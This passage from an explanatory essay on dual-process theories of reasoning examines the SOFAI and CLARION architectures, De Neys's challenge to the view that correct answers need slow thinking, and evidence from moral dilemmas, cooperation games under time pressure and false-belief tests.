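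In *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025) replaced the conventional solver with a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem in text before answering. Their main fast solver was IBM's Granite 3.3 and their main slow solver was a version of DeepSeek R1. Both have eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the scores are weak evidence of how leading models would perform.

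| Problems solved | Reasoning model alone | SOFAI |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring graphs of 25 points | 2% | 42% |
| Debugging Python programs | 37% | 70% |
| Debugging C++ programs | 40% | 73% |

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from having two solvers. The fast model had up to 15 attempts, and after each one the monitor either counted the colour clashes or ran the program on hidden test cases, then reported the errors. The reasoning model received no such reports. A fairer comparison would give it the same checks and number of attempts. Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues also report that SOFAI took less time, although in one passage they describe the reasoning model as faster on average than the fast model with repeated attempts.

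They also tested what the monitor should pass to the reasoning model when the fast model fails. Seeing the failed attempts helped the reasoning model debug programs but made it worse at colouring graphs. They suggest this is because a bug needs only a local repair, whereas fixing a wrong colour may mean recolouring the whole graph from scratch.

### Whether SOFAI behaves like a person

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues argue that three human abilities emerge in SOFAI: skill learning, adaptability and cognitive control. They use "skill learning" to mean that a task passes from slow to fast thinking with practice, as driving does. On the grid, SOFAI came to rely mainly on its fast solver after about 150 paths, or about 450 in the 2022 version.

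The curve resembles human practice, but the design largely produces it. In the 2022 version, the monitor automatically went on to the second phase at any cell from which the agent had moved 200 times or fewer. Meanwhile, the slow solver's good moves accumulated in the record that the fast solver consults.

Skills do not always transfer from a slow solver to a fast one. Yan and colleagues repeatedly retrained their neural network on the slow solvers' routes. The network's success rate rose by 13 percentage points when it learned from the solver that makes local corrections, but by only 4.5 points when it learned from the one that plans ahead. In an environment with a series of walls, learning from the planning solver cut the network's success rate from 12.6% to 4.4%. Yan and colleagues think a network that reacts to its immediate surroundings cannot reliably copy a long-range plan.

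The evidence for SOFAI's adaptability is contradictory. When its fast solver moved completely at random in the main grid experiment, the monitor used the slow solver for most moves, and the average reward was −213, close to the slow solver's −208. In the later runs with a random fast solver, the monitor used the slow solver for only about a quarter of moves at the standard setting. The average reward fell to −1,064, compared with −158 for the slow solver alone.

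Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues define cognitive control to include recognising that a situation is risky and taking more care. They tested this by raising the risk-aversion setting from 0 to 1. The slow solver's share of moves rose from 22% to 34%, and broken rules fell from 1.75 to 0.94 per path. The setting works, but the researchers decided how risky the situation was, so the experiment does not show that SOFAI can recognise risk.

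None of these experiments fitted SOFAI to human data or compared its behaviour with people's on the same task. Ganapini and colleagues called the 2022 agent's paths human-like because they resembled paths generated by decision field theory. The theory reproduces some odd patterns in human choice, such as a shift in preference when a similar option is added. But it is also SOFAI's slow solver, so the agent takes some of its moves from the theory and will naturally produce paths closer to the theory's than a fast solver alone would.

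SOFAI's likeness to people is therefore qualitative, in that it changes with practice in roughly the same direction as they do. Its developers say they aim to simulate how the two kinds of thinking interact, not how the brain works, but even this more modest aim calls for comparison with people. In their 2024 paper on graph colouring, Khandelwal and colleagues list such tests as future work, including varying the time pressure to see whether SOFAI trades accuracy for speed as people do.

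### CLARION

CLARION, an earlier architecture by the cognitive scientist Ron Sun, is meant as a theory of the human mind. In *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (2024), Sun describes its four subsystems, which handle action, factual knowledge, motivation and the regulation of the other three. Each subsystem has an explicit top level (roughly, conscious and deliberate) that works with symbols and an implicit bottom level (roughly, unconscious and intuitive) made of neural networks. The two levels interact to produce a joint result, whereas in SOFAI the fast solver always finishes before the slow one can start.

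CLARION and SOFAI also acquire skills in opposite directions. CLARION's bottom level uses Q-learning, a method that learns to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. CLARION then derives explicit rules at the top level from this implicit knowledge, much as a person may become good at a game before being able to explain the strategy. In SOFAI, skills pass from the slow solver to the fast one, as when someone memorises the rules of the road and later drives without thinking about them. People seem to learn in both directions, so a model limited to one would miss part of human learning.

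Sun and his colleagues compared CLARION with data on how people learn, but SOFAI has not been tested this way. Sun describes CLARION as "well validated against psychological data, findings, and theories", though he is assessing his own work. *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (2026), a review, notes that CLARION has simulated fewer human behaviours than ACT-R, another architecture for modelling the mind, and has not yet been shown to use what it has learned robustly and flexibly.

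## The bat-and-ball problem and whether correct answers need slow thinking

Psychologists often illustrate the default-interventionist model behind SOFAI with a question from the cognitive reflection test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost?

Many people answer 10 cents. That cannot be right, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1, and so

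x + (x + 1) = 1.10
2x = 0.10
x = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05.

In the default-interventionist explanation, the fast process subtracts $1 from $1.10 and produces 10 cents. Slow thinking could correct this, but it takes effort, which people tend to avoid when they already have a plausible answer. The few who say 5 cents supposedly thought of 10 cents first, then checked and corrected it.

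This explanation relies on exclusivity, the assumption that some answers can come only from slow thinking. The assumption applies to problems in which a tempting answer conflicts with logic or arithmetic. Every theorist accepts that fast thinking can be right on simpler questions, such as whether 9 is more than 1. In an example from De Neys, people win a prize if they draw a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray holds 10 marbles, of which 1 is red, and the large tray holds 100, of which 9 are red. The small tray offers the better chance (10% against 9%), but people often choose the large one because it has more red marbles. If exclusivity holds, only slow thinking can lead them to the small tray.

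Exclusivity is the assumption that only slow thinking produces correct answers to tricky questions. Anyone who models human reasoning as two systems and accepts this assumption would treat a correct answer to such a question as a sign that the person deliberated, and a quick answer as probably wrong.

### Hurrying people and loading their memory

The older evidence fits exclusivity, the view that correct answers need slow thinking. People who correctly answer problems like the bat-and-ball problem tend to take longer and to score higher on tests of cognitive ability. *Slower is not always better* found that correct answers to the bat-and-ball problem itself took significantly longer than 259 intuitive wrong ones. But the extra time may go to checking the answer, since someone could think of 5 cents immediately and still spend several seconds making sure of it.

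Experiments that hurry people or load their memory are a better test. If only slow thinking could produce the right answers, accuracy should collapse under these conditions, but it usually falls much less. In one of the largest such studies, which De Neys cites, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) found that average accuracy across a wide range of classic problems fell from 62% to 52%.

Some of the remaining correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but 52% is far higher than expected under exclusivity. A participant who could only follow the tempting answer would do worse than someone guessing, because the tempting answer is wrong. The ten-point drop is still evidence that slow thinking helps some people on some problems.

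### Asking for two answers

Valerie Thompson and her colleagues introduced a method for determining whether a particular person corrected a wrong first answer, which cannot be determined from group averages. Each participant answers every problem twice. They give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the problem again and take as long as they need.

*Adieu Bias*, a study of French speakers, used the method with base-rate problems, among others. A typical base-rate problem describes a group of 995 men and 5 women, one of whom, chosen at random, likes shopping. The stereotype suggests a woman, but the numbers make a man far more likely. Before each problem, participants briefly saw four dots in a 3 × 3 grid and had to memorise the pattern. They then had three seconds to answer, about the time that earlier tests had shown people needed to read the text, move the mouse and click. After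 picking out the dot pattern from four alternatives, they answered the problem again at leisure.

Exclusivity predicts that people who finish with the right answer will have started with the wrong one. *Fast logic* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) tested this in four experiments with tight deadlines and memory loads. *The Smart System 1* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) reported seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem alone. Both papers found that people who finished with the right answer had often given it the first time. After reviewing these and similar experiments, De Neys concludes that correcting a wrong first answer is the exception.

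Most people can find the bat-and-ball problem hard even if most of those who finish right were right immediately. In an invented example, 70 of 100 people answer a problem wrong both immediately and after deliberation, 20 are right both times, and 10 are wrong at first and then right. Two-thirds of those who finish right were right immediately, but only a fifth of the whole group was. Deliberation also raises accuracy from 20% to 30%, a substantial improvement even though few people corrected themselves.

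Slow thinking also seems to help people justify a correct answer, even one they could reach by intuition. When Bago and De Neys asked participants to explain their answers, those who answered 5 cents after deliberating could usually say why it was right, while those who gave that answer at the first attempt often struggled to.

These results also suggest a different explanation for why people with higher test scores do better on reasoning puzzles, which Stanovich and West had attributed to slow reasoning. In *The smart intuitor* (2020), Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys found that cognitive capacity correlated at 0.44 with giving the right answer intuitively and at 0.22 with correcting a wrong one. People of high ability may do well mainly because they have better intuitions. The comparison is somewhat biased towards this conclusion, because people who are right from the start have nothing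 to correct.

### Whether the first answer is really intuitive

One objection is that participants may still deliberate a little before their first answer. De Neys replies that supporters of exclusivity relied on the same deadlines and memory tasks, usually one at a time, whereas the newer experiments often combine them. In control studies, an even shorter deadline or heavier memory load typically made no difference.

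He concedes that he cannot rule out the objection. No two-system theory specifies how many seconds of thought, or how much use of memory, counts as deliberation, so a defender of exclusivity can always respond to a correct first answer by claiming that the deadline was too generous. Experiments therefore cannot refute exclusivity. But this defence is unattractive, because if three seconds of reading and clicking leave enough time for deliberation, then deliberation is not the slow and laborious process that the theory describes.

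The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, rejected the possibility that the first answers were right by chance in its report on Bago and De Neys's work. Participants answered differently depending on whether the tempting answer to a problem conflicted with logic, which they would not have done if they had been guessing.

### Doubts behind wrong answers

Other experiments study people who get the answer wrong. They compare each tricky problem with a control version in which the tempting answer is correct. In the tray problem, putting 11 red marbles in the large tray instead of 9 makes that tray the better choice by both number and proportion. A control version of the bat-and-ball problem could state that the bat costs a dollar.

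Most studies find that people who choose the wrong tray take longer over the tricky version than the other one and feel less confident about it, even under time pressure or with a memory load. If they were unaware of the proportions, they should treat both versions alike. De Neys interprets the difference as evidence that the fast process has registered the correct answer as well as the tempting one, though he notes that a few studies found no such effect.

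Beucler and De Neys (2026), in *When fast is right and slow is wrong*, describe a similar result with a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two" and overlook that it was Noah's ark. Those who fell for the trick were less confident than when they answered ordinary questions correctly, even in their hurried first answers.

Lower confidence is weaker evidence than a correct first answer. A person can sense that something is wrong with "two" without thinking of Noah, and can distrust 10 cents without realizing that the ball costs 5. The doubt shows that the fast process is sensitive to the conflict, but not that it produced the right answer.

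### The switch problem

A two-system model has to explain how people know when to start deliberating. Sometimes the environment prompts them, as when someone expects a new colleague called Sue to be a woman and then hears that Sue is a man. It is harder to explain how people know to deliberate when they already have a plausible answer and get no feedback.

Theorists such as Kahneman and Stanovich have traditionally held that the slow process monitors the fast one and intervenes when the fast answer conflicts with its own. De Neys objects that this is circular if exclusivity holds, meaning that only slow thinking can produce the correct answer. A person who has just thought of 10 cents can notice a conflict with 5 cents only if they have also thought of 5 cents, so slow thinking must have run before they could detect that it was needed.

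One proposed solution, suggested by Kahneman and by De Neys in earlier work, is that the slow process always runs in a low-effort mode, which is enough to detect conflicts and trigger more effort. De Neys now rejects this. If low-effort thinking can produce the correct answer, that answer does not require demanding thought, and people of every ability should be able to find it. If it cannot, it has no other answer to compare with 10 cents and so cannot detect a conflict.

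Evans and others proposed a third system that automatically compares the answers of the other two. The slow process then no longer has to do two jobs at once, but the third system still cannot compare the answers until the slow process produces one.

In parallel models, both processes start together on every problem, so there is no switch from fast to slow thinking to explain. De Neys rejects these models for much the same reasons as Evans and Stanovich do. They would demand constant effort and make the fast process wait for the slow one. If the slow process could turn itself off to save effort, one would again have to explain when it turns on.

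The remaining possibility is that people never switch to slow thinking on their own, and deliberate only when they have no intuition or someone tells them to. De Neys accepts that this view is coherent. It explains why some people answer 10 cents, but not why others start with 10 cents and correct themselves without help.

His case against low-effort checking is less conclusive than the others, because people can sometimes reject an answer without finding a better one. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20, so 10 cents is wrong. This works only where checking is easier than solving. In the tray problem, checking a choice means comparing the proportions, which already solves the problem. Something also has to prompt the check, and the popularity of 10 cents as an answer suggests that people often skip it.

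An artificial agent can rely on checking more than a person can, because an engineer can attach an external checker and run it on every fast answer. SOFAI's monitor did this when it simulated plans before accepting them. An agent that checks every answer doesn't need a signal to start checking, and a failed check is a reason to call the slow solver. For questions with no easy test, such as whether a customer will like a present, the agent has the same difficulty as a person.

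### De Neys's model

De Neys solves the switch problem by giving up exclusivity. In his model, the fast process can produce several competing intuitions, including the one that theorists had thought only slow thinking could produce. Each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, which depends mainly on how far practice has made the answer automatic. Schoolchildren spend years on fractions, for example, so an adult may have an intuition about the proportions of marbles as well as their number.

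The fast process continuously calculates an uncertainty, U, from the strengths of the two intuitions:

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

The vertical bars give the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. The uncertainty, U, is higher when the strengths are closer. Deliberation starts when U reaches a threshold and stops when U falls below it. The calculation takes no effort and uses only what the fast process has already produced, so it avoids the circularity.

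Here is how the model would apply to the bat-and-ball problem with a threshold of 0.7. The strengths are invented.

| Strength of "10 cents" | Strength of "5 cents" | U | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | The person answers 10 cents without deliberating |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | The person starts to deliberate |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | After suppressing "10 cents", the person stops and answers 5 cents |
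| 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.65 | After finding reasons for "10 cents", the person stops and answers 10 cents |

The person in the top row gives the wrong answer but is somewhat uncertain about it. On a control problem with a single intuition of strength 0.8, U would be only 0.2. The model therefore explains why people who answer wrongly can feel less sure of their answer and still not reconsider it.

Someone who starts to deliberate with strengths of 0.8 and 0.6 may finish in either of the last two rows. Deliberation changes the strengths, sometimes by suppressing an intuition and sometimes by finding a justification for it. Suppressing "10 cents" raises uncertainty at first. As its strength falls from 0.8 to 0.6, U rises from 0.8 to 1, and U drops below the threshold only once that strength is below 0.3. Justifying "10 cents" can also bring U below the threshold, so the model explains when people stop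 thinking but allows them to stop with a wrong answer.

If a problem prompts no intuition, both strengths are zero, U is 1, and the person has to deliberate. A single weak intuition has a similar effect, since U is 0.8 when its strength is 0.2 and it has no competitor.

De Neys thinks the formula is probably too simple. Two intuitions with strengths of 0.1 produce the same U as two with strengths of 0.9, though only the second conflict seems worth much effort. He suggests multiplying U by both strengths, which would reduce it to 0.01 for the weak pair and 0.81 for the strong pair. But this change would undo another part of the model, because on a completely unfamiliar problem both strengths are zero, so U would also be zero and the person would never start to think.

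A larger weakness is that the model includes no way to measure the strengths or the threshold, so researchers who choose these numbers after seeing the results can make the formula fit almost anything. However, De Neys assumes that people consciously feel the uncertainty and can report it, so confidence ratings should predict who goes on to deliberate. This is consistent with Thompson's earlier finding that people spend less time rethinking answers they feel confident about.

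### Replies from other researchers

More than 60 researchers responded to the paper in 34 published commentaries, and few defended strict exclusivity. Stanovich and Maggie Toplak wrote that they had abandoned the assumption by 2000. De Neys disputes the date because Evans and Stanovich were still arguing in 2013 that the effects of memory load showed that correct answers require slow thinking. He agrees that both men have now given up the assumption.

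Dewey, in *Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation*, defends a weaker version of the view that correct answers need slow thinking. Dewey separates generating an answer from selecting it. Both 10 cents and 5 cents might come to mind intuitively, as De Neys's model requires, but people might still choose 5 cents only after deliberating. The switch problem does not rule this out. Dewey accepts that the two-response experiments count against the strict form of this claim, because many participants select the right answer at the first attempt. Dewey therefore proposes classifying answers by how likely they are to be selected through deliberation, and checking those likelihoods by experiment. De Neys replies that he claimed only that the fast process can generate the right answer, not that it always will. This makes the two positions quite close, but Dewey's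 is more useful for predicting behaviour because it calls for probabilities.

Keith Frankish drew attention to problems for which people have no intuition. De Neys agrees that exclusivity still holds for these problems, because a person who has never had the chance to make an answer automatic must work it out. Most people have to do this for 17 × 24. It is less clear how the answer to the bat-and-ball problem could become automatic, since remembering "5 cents" doesn't help when the prices change. People could instead learn to automatically apply the method of subtracting the difference in price from the total and halving the remainder, which might take very little time with small round numbers.

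People's intuitive answers may also be right for the wrong reasons. Simon Handley and his co-authors pointed to evidence that quick judgments about logical arguments can depend on superficial features that usually accompany valid ones, such as repeated information. Someone who relies on such features will look like a good intuitive reasoner until they meet a problem where the features suggest the wrong answer. De Neys thinks it unlikely that people have picked up cues with no real connection to the correct answer in so many different areas, but he regards the question as open.

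Several commentators suggested that people start deliberating when their thinking stops running smoothly. De Neys answers that this doesn't explain why the thought of 10 cents should run less smoothly than a correct answer would. Others asked what makes a person stop deliberating if they cannot settle on an answer. In the basic model, two equally strong intuitions would keep someone thinking forever. De Neys suggests that people eventually stop because they lose interest or because they are neglecting other tasks, but he has not built either factor into the formula.

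In *Conflict paradigms cannot reveal competence*, Feiman objects to the problems themselves. He compares using tempting wrong answers to study reasoning to shackling weights to people's ankles to study how they walk. The psychologist Jean Piaget once showed children two equal rows of coins, then spread one row out. Children as old as six denied that the numbers were equal, and Piaget concluded that they could not reason about number. Later researchers removed the misleading cue and found that much younger children understood far more than he had thought.

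The objection does little damage to De Neys's account of switching, because explaining when people override a temptation requires studying temptations. It is more serious for his claim that correct intuitions come from practice, for which he says there is little direct evidence. Training studies provide some. In *Debiasing System 1*, a short training led most participants to solve base-rate and similar problems correctly from the outset, and the improvement lasted at least two months. Training can evidently create correct intuitions, although untrained people may have acquired theirs in some other way.

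Some commentators would abandon two-system theory altogether, including Melnikoff and Bargh, who had earlier attacked the list of paired features. One reason is that the switch problem may exist only because theorists divided thinking in two. Suppose people learn from experience how much effort is worthwhile on each kind of problem, and then use about that much. This account doesn't require comparing a fast answer with a slow one, so it avoids the circularity. De Neys responds that single-process theories must also explain why a person moves from little effort to more. That is true, but one explanation is that people have learned when more effort is worthwhile.

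This kind of learning requires feedback, though. A person who answers 10 cents and never hears that it was wrong has no reason to try harder next time. De Neys's mechanism can work without feedback, but only if the right answer already has some strength. The two accounts are compatible, and people may well use both mechanisms. De Neys doubts that experiments can reveal a difference in kind between fast and slow thinking, and defends the two-system framework only as a convenient way to organise research. This is a much more modest claim than the one Kahneman's readers probably remember.

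### Who benefits from thinking longer

Wrong answers do not seem to come only from a failure to deliberate. Beucler and De Neys report that telling people to stop and think brings only small improvements. Paying people for correct answers, even very large amounts, does not help much either, and on some problems it makes their answers worse.

Beucler and colleagues conducted a large meta-analysis of how often people corrected a wrong first answer. Among people only mildly prone to such errors, those who thought for longer were more likely to correct themselves, but extra time made little difference for the most error-prone.

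One possible reason, based on De Neys's model, is that people whose intuition for "5 cents" is very weak have little reason to doubt "10 cents" and may spend the extra time looking for reasons to keep it. A simpler explanation is that some people don't know the arithmetic or probability rule that a problem requires, so extra time won't help them.

The comparison alone does not show what would happen if a given person thought for longer. Participants chose how long to take, and those who found a problem hardest may have taken the most time, which would hide some of the benefit of thinking longer. But when researchers controlled the encouragement to think, through instructions or payment, the effects were weak, which also suggests that thinking longer helps little. Training can produce better intuitions, which may help the most error-prone people more than advice to slow down.

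## Moral dilemmas, cooperation and reading other minds

Psychologists have applied the two-system model to problems with an undisputed correct answer, such as the bat-and-ball problem, and also to questions about what is right, what is fair and what someone else believes. For each of these questions, a theorist has to decide which answer comes from the fast process and which from the slow one.

| Domain | Fast process favours | Slow process favours |
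|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | The tempting answer | The correct answer |
| Moral dilemmas | Refusing to harm anyone | Saving the most lives |
| Cooperation, if intuition is selfish | Keeping one's money | Sharing it |
| Cooperation, if intuition is cooperative | Sharing one's money | Keeping it |
| Reading other minds | A quick prediction that ignores some kinds of belief | A considered judgment about any belief |

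### Moral dilemmas

In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a bystander into its path. Refusing to push is the deontological answer, since deontology holds that some acts are wrong whatever good they do. Pushing is the utilitarian answer because fewer people die. In 2001, the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues proposed a two-system model of such choices, in which people refuse because of a fast emotional reaction against harming the bystander, and accept pushing only when slower reasoning about harms and benefits overrides that reaction.

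Early evidence on moral dilemmas resembled the evidence from logic puzzles. De Neys cites studies in which people who gave utilitarian answers took longer and scored higher on tests of cognitive ability. In other studies, people gave fewer utilitarian answers when they were hurried or had their memory loaded. Later studies, including some large replications, often found no such effects.

Bago and De Neys then ran four two-response studies of moral dilemmas, published as *The intuitive greater good* (2019). Greene's model predicts that people who end with the utilitarian answer will have rejected that answer at first, but most of them had given it at the first attempt. One likely reason is that comparing five deaths with one takes hardly any working memory.

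People who refuse to kill one person to save several also seem to notice quickly how many lives are at stake. Like people who choose the wrong tray of marbles, they were slower and less confident than on control versions, which ask, for example, whether to kill five people to save one. The difference remained when researchers limited their chance to deliberate.

Greene now accepts that utilitarian answers are not reliably slower, but he still thinks that they come from a different process than non-utilitarian ones. His main evidence comes from patients with brain damage. Those with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who have weaker emotional responses, are far more likely than other people to give utilitarian answers. Several studies found that patients with damage to the hippocampus are less likely to give them, though Greene notes one conflicting study. People's willingness to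 cause a death also depends on whether they would have to push the victim or flip a switch, a difference they find hard to justify. Greene would therefore keep the distinction between an emotional and a more rational response, but give up the claim that the emotional one comes first. This change may preserve the theory, but the theory would no longer predict how people answer when they are in a hurry.

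It is also unclear what reasoning adds to moral judgment. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) links reasoning to utilitarian answers. But *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. Both findings could be true, since people who reason well may differ from others in many ways besides how long they think about a dilemma.

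Part of the difficulty is that some people may refuse to push because they follow a rule against killing, and others because they would rather do nothing. The lecture notes *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement* compare Bago and De Neys's results with a 2017 study by Gawronski and colleagues. Both findings conflict with the evidence for a two-process theory, but they also appear to conflict with each other, so there is no obvious replacement for Greene's original model if it is rejected.

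### Two opposite theories of cooperation

David Rand and his colleagues hold that most people's first impulse is to cooperate and that deliberation can make them more selfish. They call this the social heuristics hypothesis. In their view, cooperation usually benefits people in everyday life, because they meet again and care about their reputations, so for most people it becomes a habit. Someone who stops to think in a one-off, anonymous game will realise that cooperating doesn't benefit them there. People whose daily lives have rewarded selfishness will have selfish habits, and deliberation gives them no reason to change. Some other psychologists hold that people's first impulse is selfish and that sharing takes deliberate self-control.

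The two theories make opposite predictions about hurried people, but only when they are dealing with strangers they will never meet again. De Neys points out that nobody thinks a parent has to deliberate before sharing with a child.

Rand, Greene and Martin Nowak reported ten studies of economic games in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012). People who decided faster cooperated more. Because cooperative people might just be quicker, the three also ran two experiments in which they controlled decision time.

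The experiments used a public goods game for four strangers. In the laboratory version, each player has $4 and chooses how much to put into a common project. The experimenters double the total and divide it equally among the four, so each player gets back only half of their own contribution. If all four contribute everything, each leaves with $8. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the fourth leaves with $10 and the others with $6 each.

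Some players had to decide in less than 10 seconds, and the others had to wait at least 10 seconds. About half of the hurried players missed the deadline, and Rand, Greene and Nowak left them out of the analysis. The hurried players who met the deadline contributed more than the players who had to wait.

Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the laboratory experiment in 21 labs across 12 countries, with 3,596 participants aged 18 to 34. Rand advised on the design. This time 65.9% of the hurried players missed the deadline, while 7.5% of the delayed players answered too early. The table shows how much more of their money the hurried players contributed than the delayed players did, in percentage points.

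| | Original laboratory experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Only players who kept to the time limits | 15.31 | 10.37 |
| All players | 8.6 | −0.37 |

Even in the original experiment, the difference for all players was not statistically significant. In the replication it was almost exactly zero.

Leaving out players who miss the deadline can create a difference between hurried and unhurried groups even when hurrying has no effect. Suppose that half of all people are naturally quick and contribute 70% of their money, half are naturally slow and contribute 50%, and hurrying changes nobody's choice. Only the quick people meet the deadline, so the hurried group averages 70%. Nearly everyone in the other group manages to wait, so that group averages about 60%, or 10 points less.

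Including everyone has a different weakness, which Bouwmeester and colleagues acknowledge. If many people ignore the instruction to hurry, the comparison understates any effect that hurrying has on those who obey. A rough calculation shows by how much. In the replication, 34.1% of the hurried group and 7.5% of the delayed group decided in time to count as fast, a gap of 26.6 percentage points. If deciding fast really raised a person's contribution by 10.37 points, and the instructions had no other effect, the difference between the full groups should have been

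0.266 × 10.37 ≈ 2.8 points

The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.60 to 1.86, so an effect as large as 10 points is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

Rand replied in a commentary, which the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure* summarises. He welcomed the result for players who kept to the time limits, which was similar to his own finding. He conceded that the result for all players raised important questions about whether time pressure affects cooperation at all. But he considered the replication ambiguous, because either a real effect or a biased selection of players could produce the same pattern. He also presented further analyses in support of a real effect, arguing that meeting the deadline was unrelated to the characteristics researchers had measured. That would only partly rule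 out biased selection, because players who met the deadline could still differ in ways nobody had measured.

A better solution is to get more players to meet the deadline. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, ran the game online with 935 people in the United Kingdom. They let players practise with the on-screen slider and withheld game earnings from anyone who broke the time limit. Most players in both groups then complied, and the results supported intuitive cooperation. Isler and colleagues also checked whether hurried players contributed more only because they had misunderstood the game, and concluded that this was not the case. According to them, none of 12 earlier time-limit studies by researchers outside Rand's group had found a positive effect.

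Rand's (2019) meta-analysis, *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, combined 91 experiments that used time limits, memory loads and other means to encourage either intuition or deliberation. It included players whether or not they followed the instructions. Encouraging intuition raised cooperation by 3.1 percentage points on average. The effect was larger in experiments that encouraged people to rely on emotion, and excluding these reduced it to 1.6 points. Another meta-analysis, of about 80 experiments, found a statistically insignificant effect of 1 point when the emotion experiments were excluded. Its calculations imply that a single experiment would need about 50,000 participants to detect an effect of that size reliably.

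The evidence therefore slightly favours Rand's theory over the theory that intuition is selfish. But an average effect of 1 to 3 points is little help in predicting what a particular person will do.

### Choosing twice in economic games

An average can stay the same even when people change their minds, if they change in opposite directions. Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys (2021) therefore used the two-response method in the seven studies reported in *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*. Players had between 2 and 6 seconds to make their first choice.

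The studies covered three games. In the dictator game, a player divides points with a stranger. In the ultimatum game, a player accepts or rejects a stranger's offer, and rejecting it leaves both with nothing. Bago and colleagues count rejecting an unfair offer as prosocial, because the player gives up their share to punish selfishness. The third game was a two-player public goods game. Between 95 and 112 Hungarian students signed up for each of the first three studies. Another 119 English speakers took part in the stricter version of the dictator game, which had a 2-second deadline and a harder pattern to memorise.

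| Game | Final selfish choices that reversed the first choice | Final prosocial choices that reversed the first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 15.1% | 20.2% |
| Ultimatum | 21.2% | 9.4% |
| Public goods | 16.0% | 18.2% |
| Dictator, stricter version | 8.3% | 27.7% |

Some people seem to have selfish intuitions and others prosocial ones, and most keep to them. If intuition were always selfish, nearly every final prosocial choice would reverse a selfish first choice, and if it were always cooperative, nearly every final selfish choice would reverse a prosocial one. None of these studies found either pattern.

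Players probably didn't repeat their first choices just to look consistent, because separate groups who chose only once, with no deadline, were selfish about as often as the main groups were in their final choices. Players probably weren't clicking at random either, because they usually chose the fair option in control problems where it also earned them the most.

The public goods results are still compatible with a small effect of the kind Rand predicts. After deliberating, players switched to the selfish choice on 10.6% of trials and to the cooperative one on 6.1%. Cooperation therefore fell by 4.5 percentage points, from about 38% to 34%.

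### Reading other minds

In a reply to De Neys, Jason Low, Stephen Butterfill and John Michael argue that fast and slow processes do give different answers when people work out what somebody else believes. Their evidence comes from false-belief tests. In a typical test, a child watches a character put an object in one place and leave. Someone then moves the object, and the child has to predict where the character will look for it.

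Researchers can ask the child where the character will look, or record where the child looks just before the character returns. In a 1994 study by Wendy Clements and Josef Perner, three-year-olds looked towards the correct place but gave the wrong answer aloud. This suggests that a fast process, which guides the eyes, can register a false belief before the child can reason about it explicitly.

The main argument relies on what psychologists call a signature limit, a mistake that one process makes and no other process under consideration would make. Low and Watts found such a mistake in 2013. When a character was wrong about an object's location, three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults all looked towards the correct place. When the character was wrong about an object's identity, such as believing there were two toys after seeing the red side and then the blue side of one toy, all three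 groups looked towards the wrong place. Spoken answers improved with age in both tests.

The natural interpretation is that the fast process can track where people think things are, but not whether they think two things are the same. Adults can work out beliefs about identity by reasoning, but their eyes still go to the wrong place. So exclusivity seems to hold for questions about identity.

De Neys argues that practice can make an answer automatic. Low and his co-authors reply that practice shows only that some fast process could produce the answer. The process guiding the eyes may still never learn to handle identity, and the adults' results suggest that it doesn't.

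The disagreement partly reflects what the experiments measure. In De Neys's field, participants usually give both the hurried answer and the considered one by picking an option. Glances are not explicit answers, and a child may look towards a place without being able to say why. Other researchers record the curve of a mouse movement or early muscle activity. An experiment that records only choices will miss a fast process that affects the eyes or hands but not the choice. But glances are harder to interpret, and Low and his co-authors acknowledge that not everyone accepts them as evidence of two separate processes.

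Low and his co-authors also describe an experiment that seems to conflict with De Neys's model, in which uncertainty starts deliberation. Ted Ruffman and colleagues had children watch a character called Ed acquire a false belief, then bet on which of two slides he would come down. Younger children looked towards the right slide but bet everything on the wrong one. Low and his co-authors treat the bet as the product of slow thinking. If they are right, the children deliberated without feeling uncertain. But the children might just have had a strong, wrong intuition and not deliberated at all, in which case the result doesn't conflict with the model.

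### Applying a rule from one domain in another

A program meant to predict hurried people may go wrong if its developer measures the effect of hurrying once and uses the result everywhere. Suppose the developer starts with Lawson, Larrick and Soll's study, in which time pressure and similar constraints lowered accuracy on classic reasoning problems by ten percentage points. In the marble problem, for example, the correct choice is also the one most likely to win a prize, so the developer writes the rule "under time pressure, people choose the most profitable option 10 percentage points less often".

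In the public goods game, the most profitable option is to contribute nothing. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that players contribute either all of their $4 or none of it, and that 60% contribute when they have time to think. The rule predicts that 70% will contribute when hurried. For a group of four, who have $16 between them, the average amounts in the common project before doubling would be:

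| | Players who contribute | Common project |
|---|---|---|
| Unhurried players | 60% | $9.60 |
| Hurried players, by the rule from logic puzzles | 70% | $11.20 |
| Hurried players, by Rand's average of 3.1 points | 63.1% | $10.10 |
| Hurried players, by the replication's −0.37 points | 59.6% | $9.54 |

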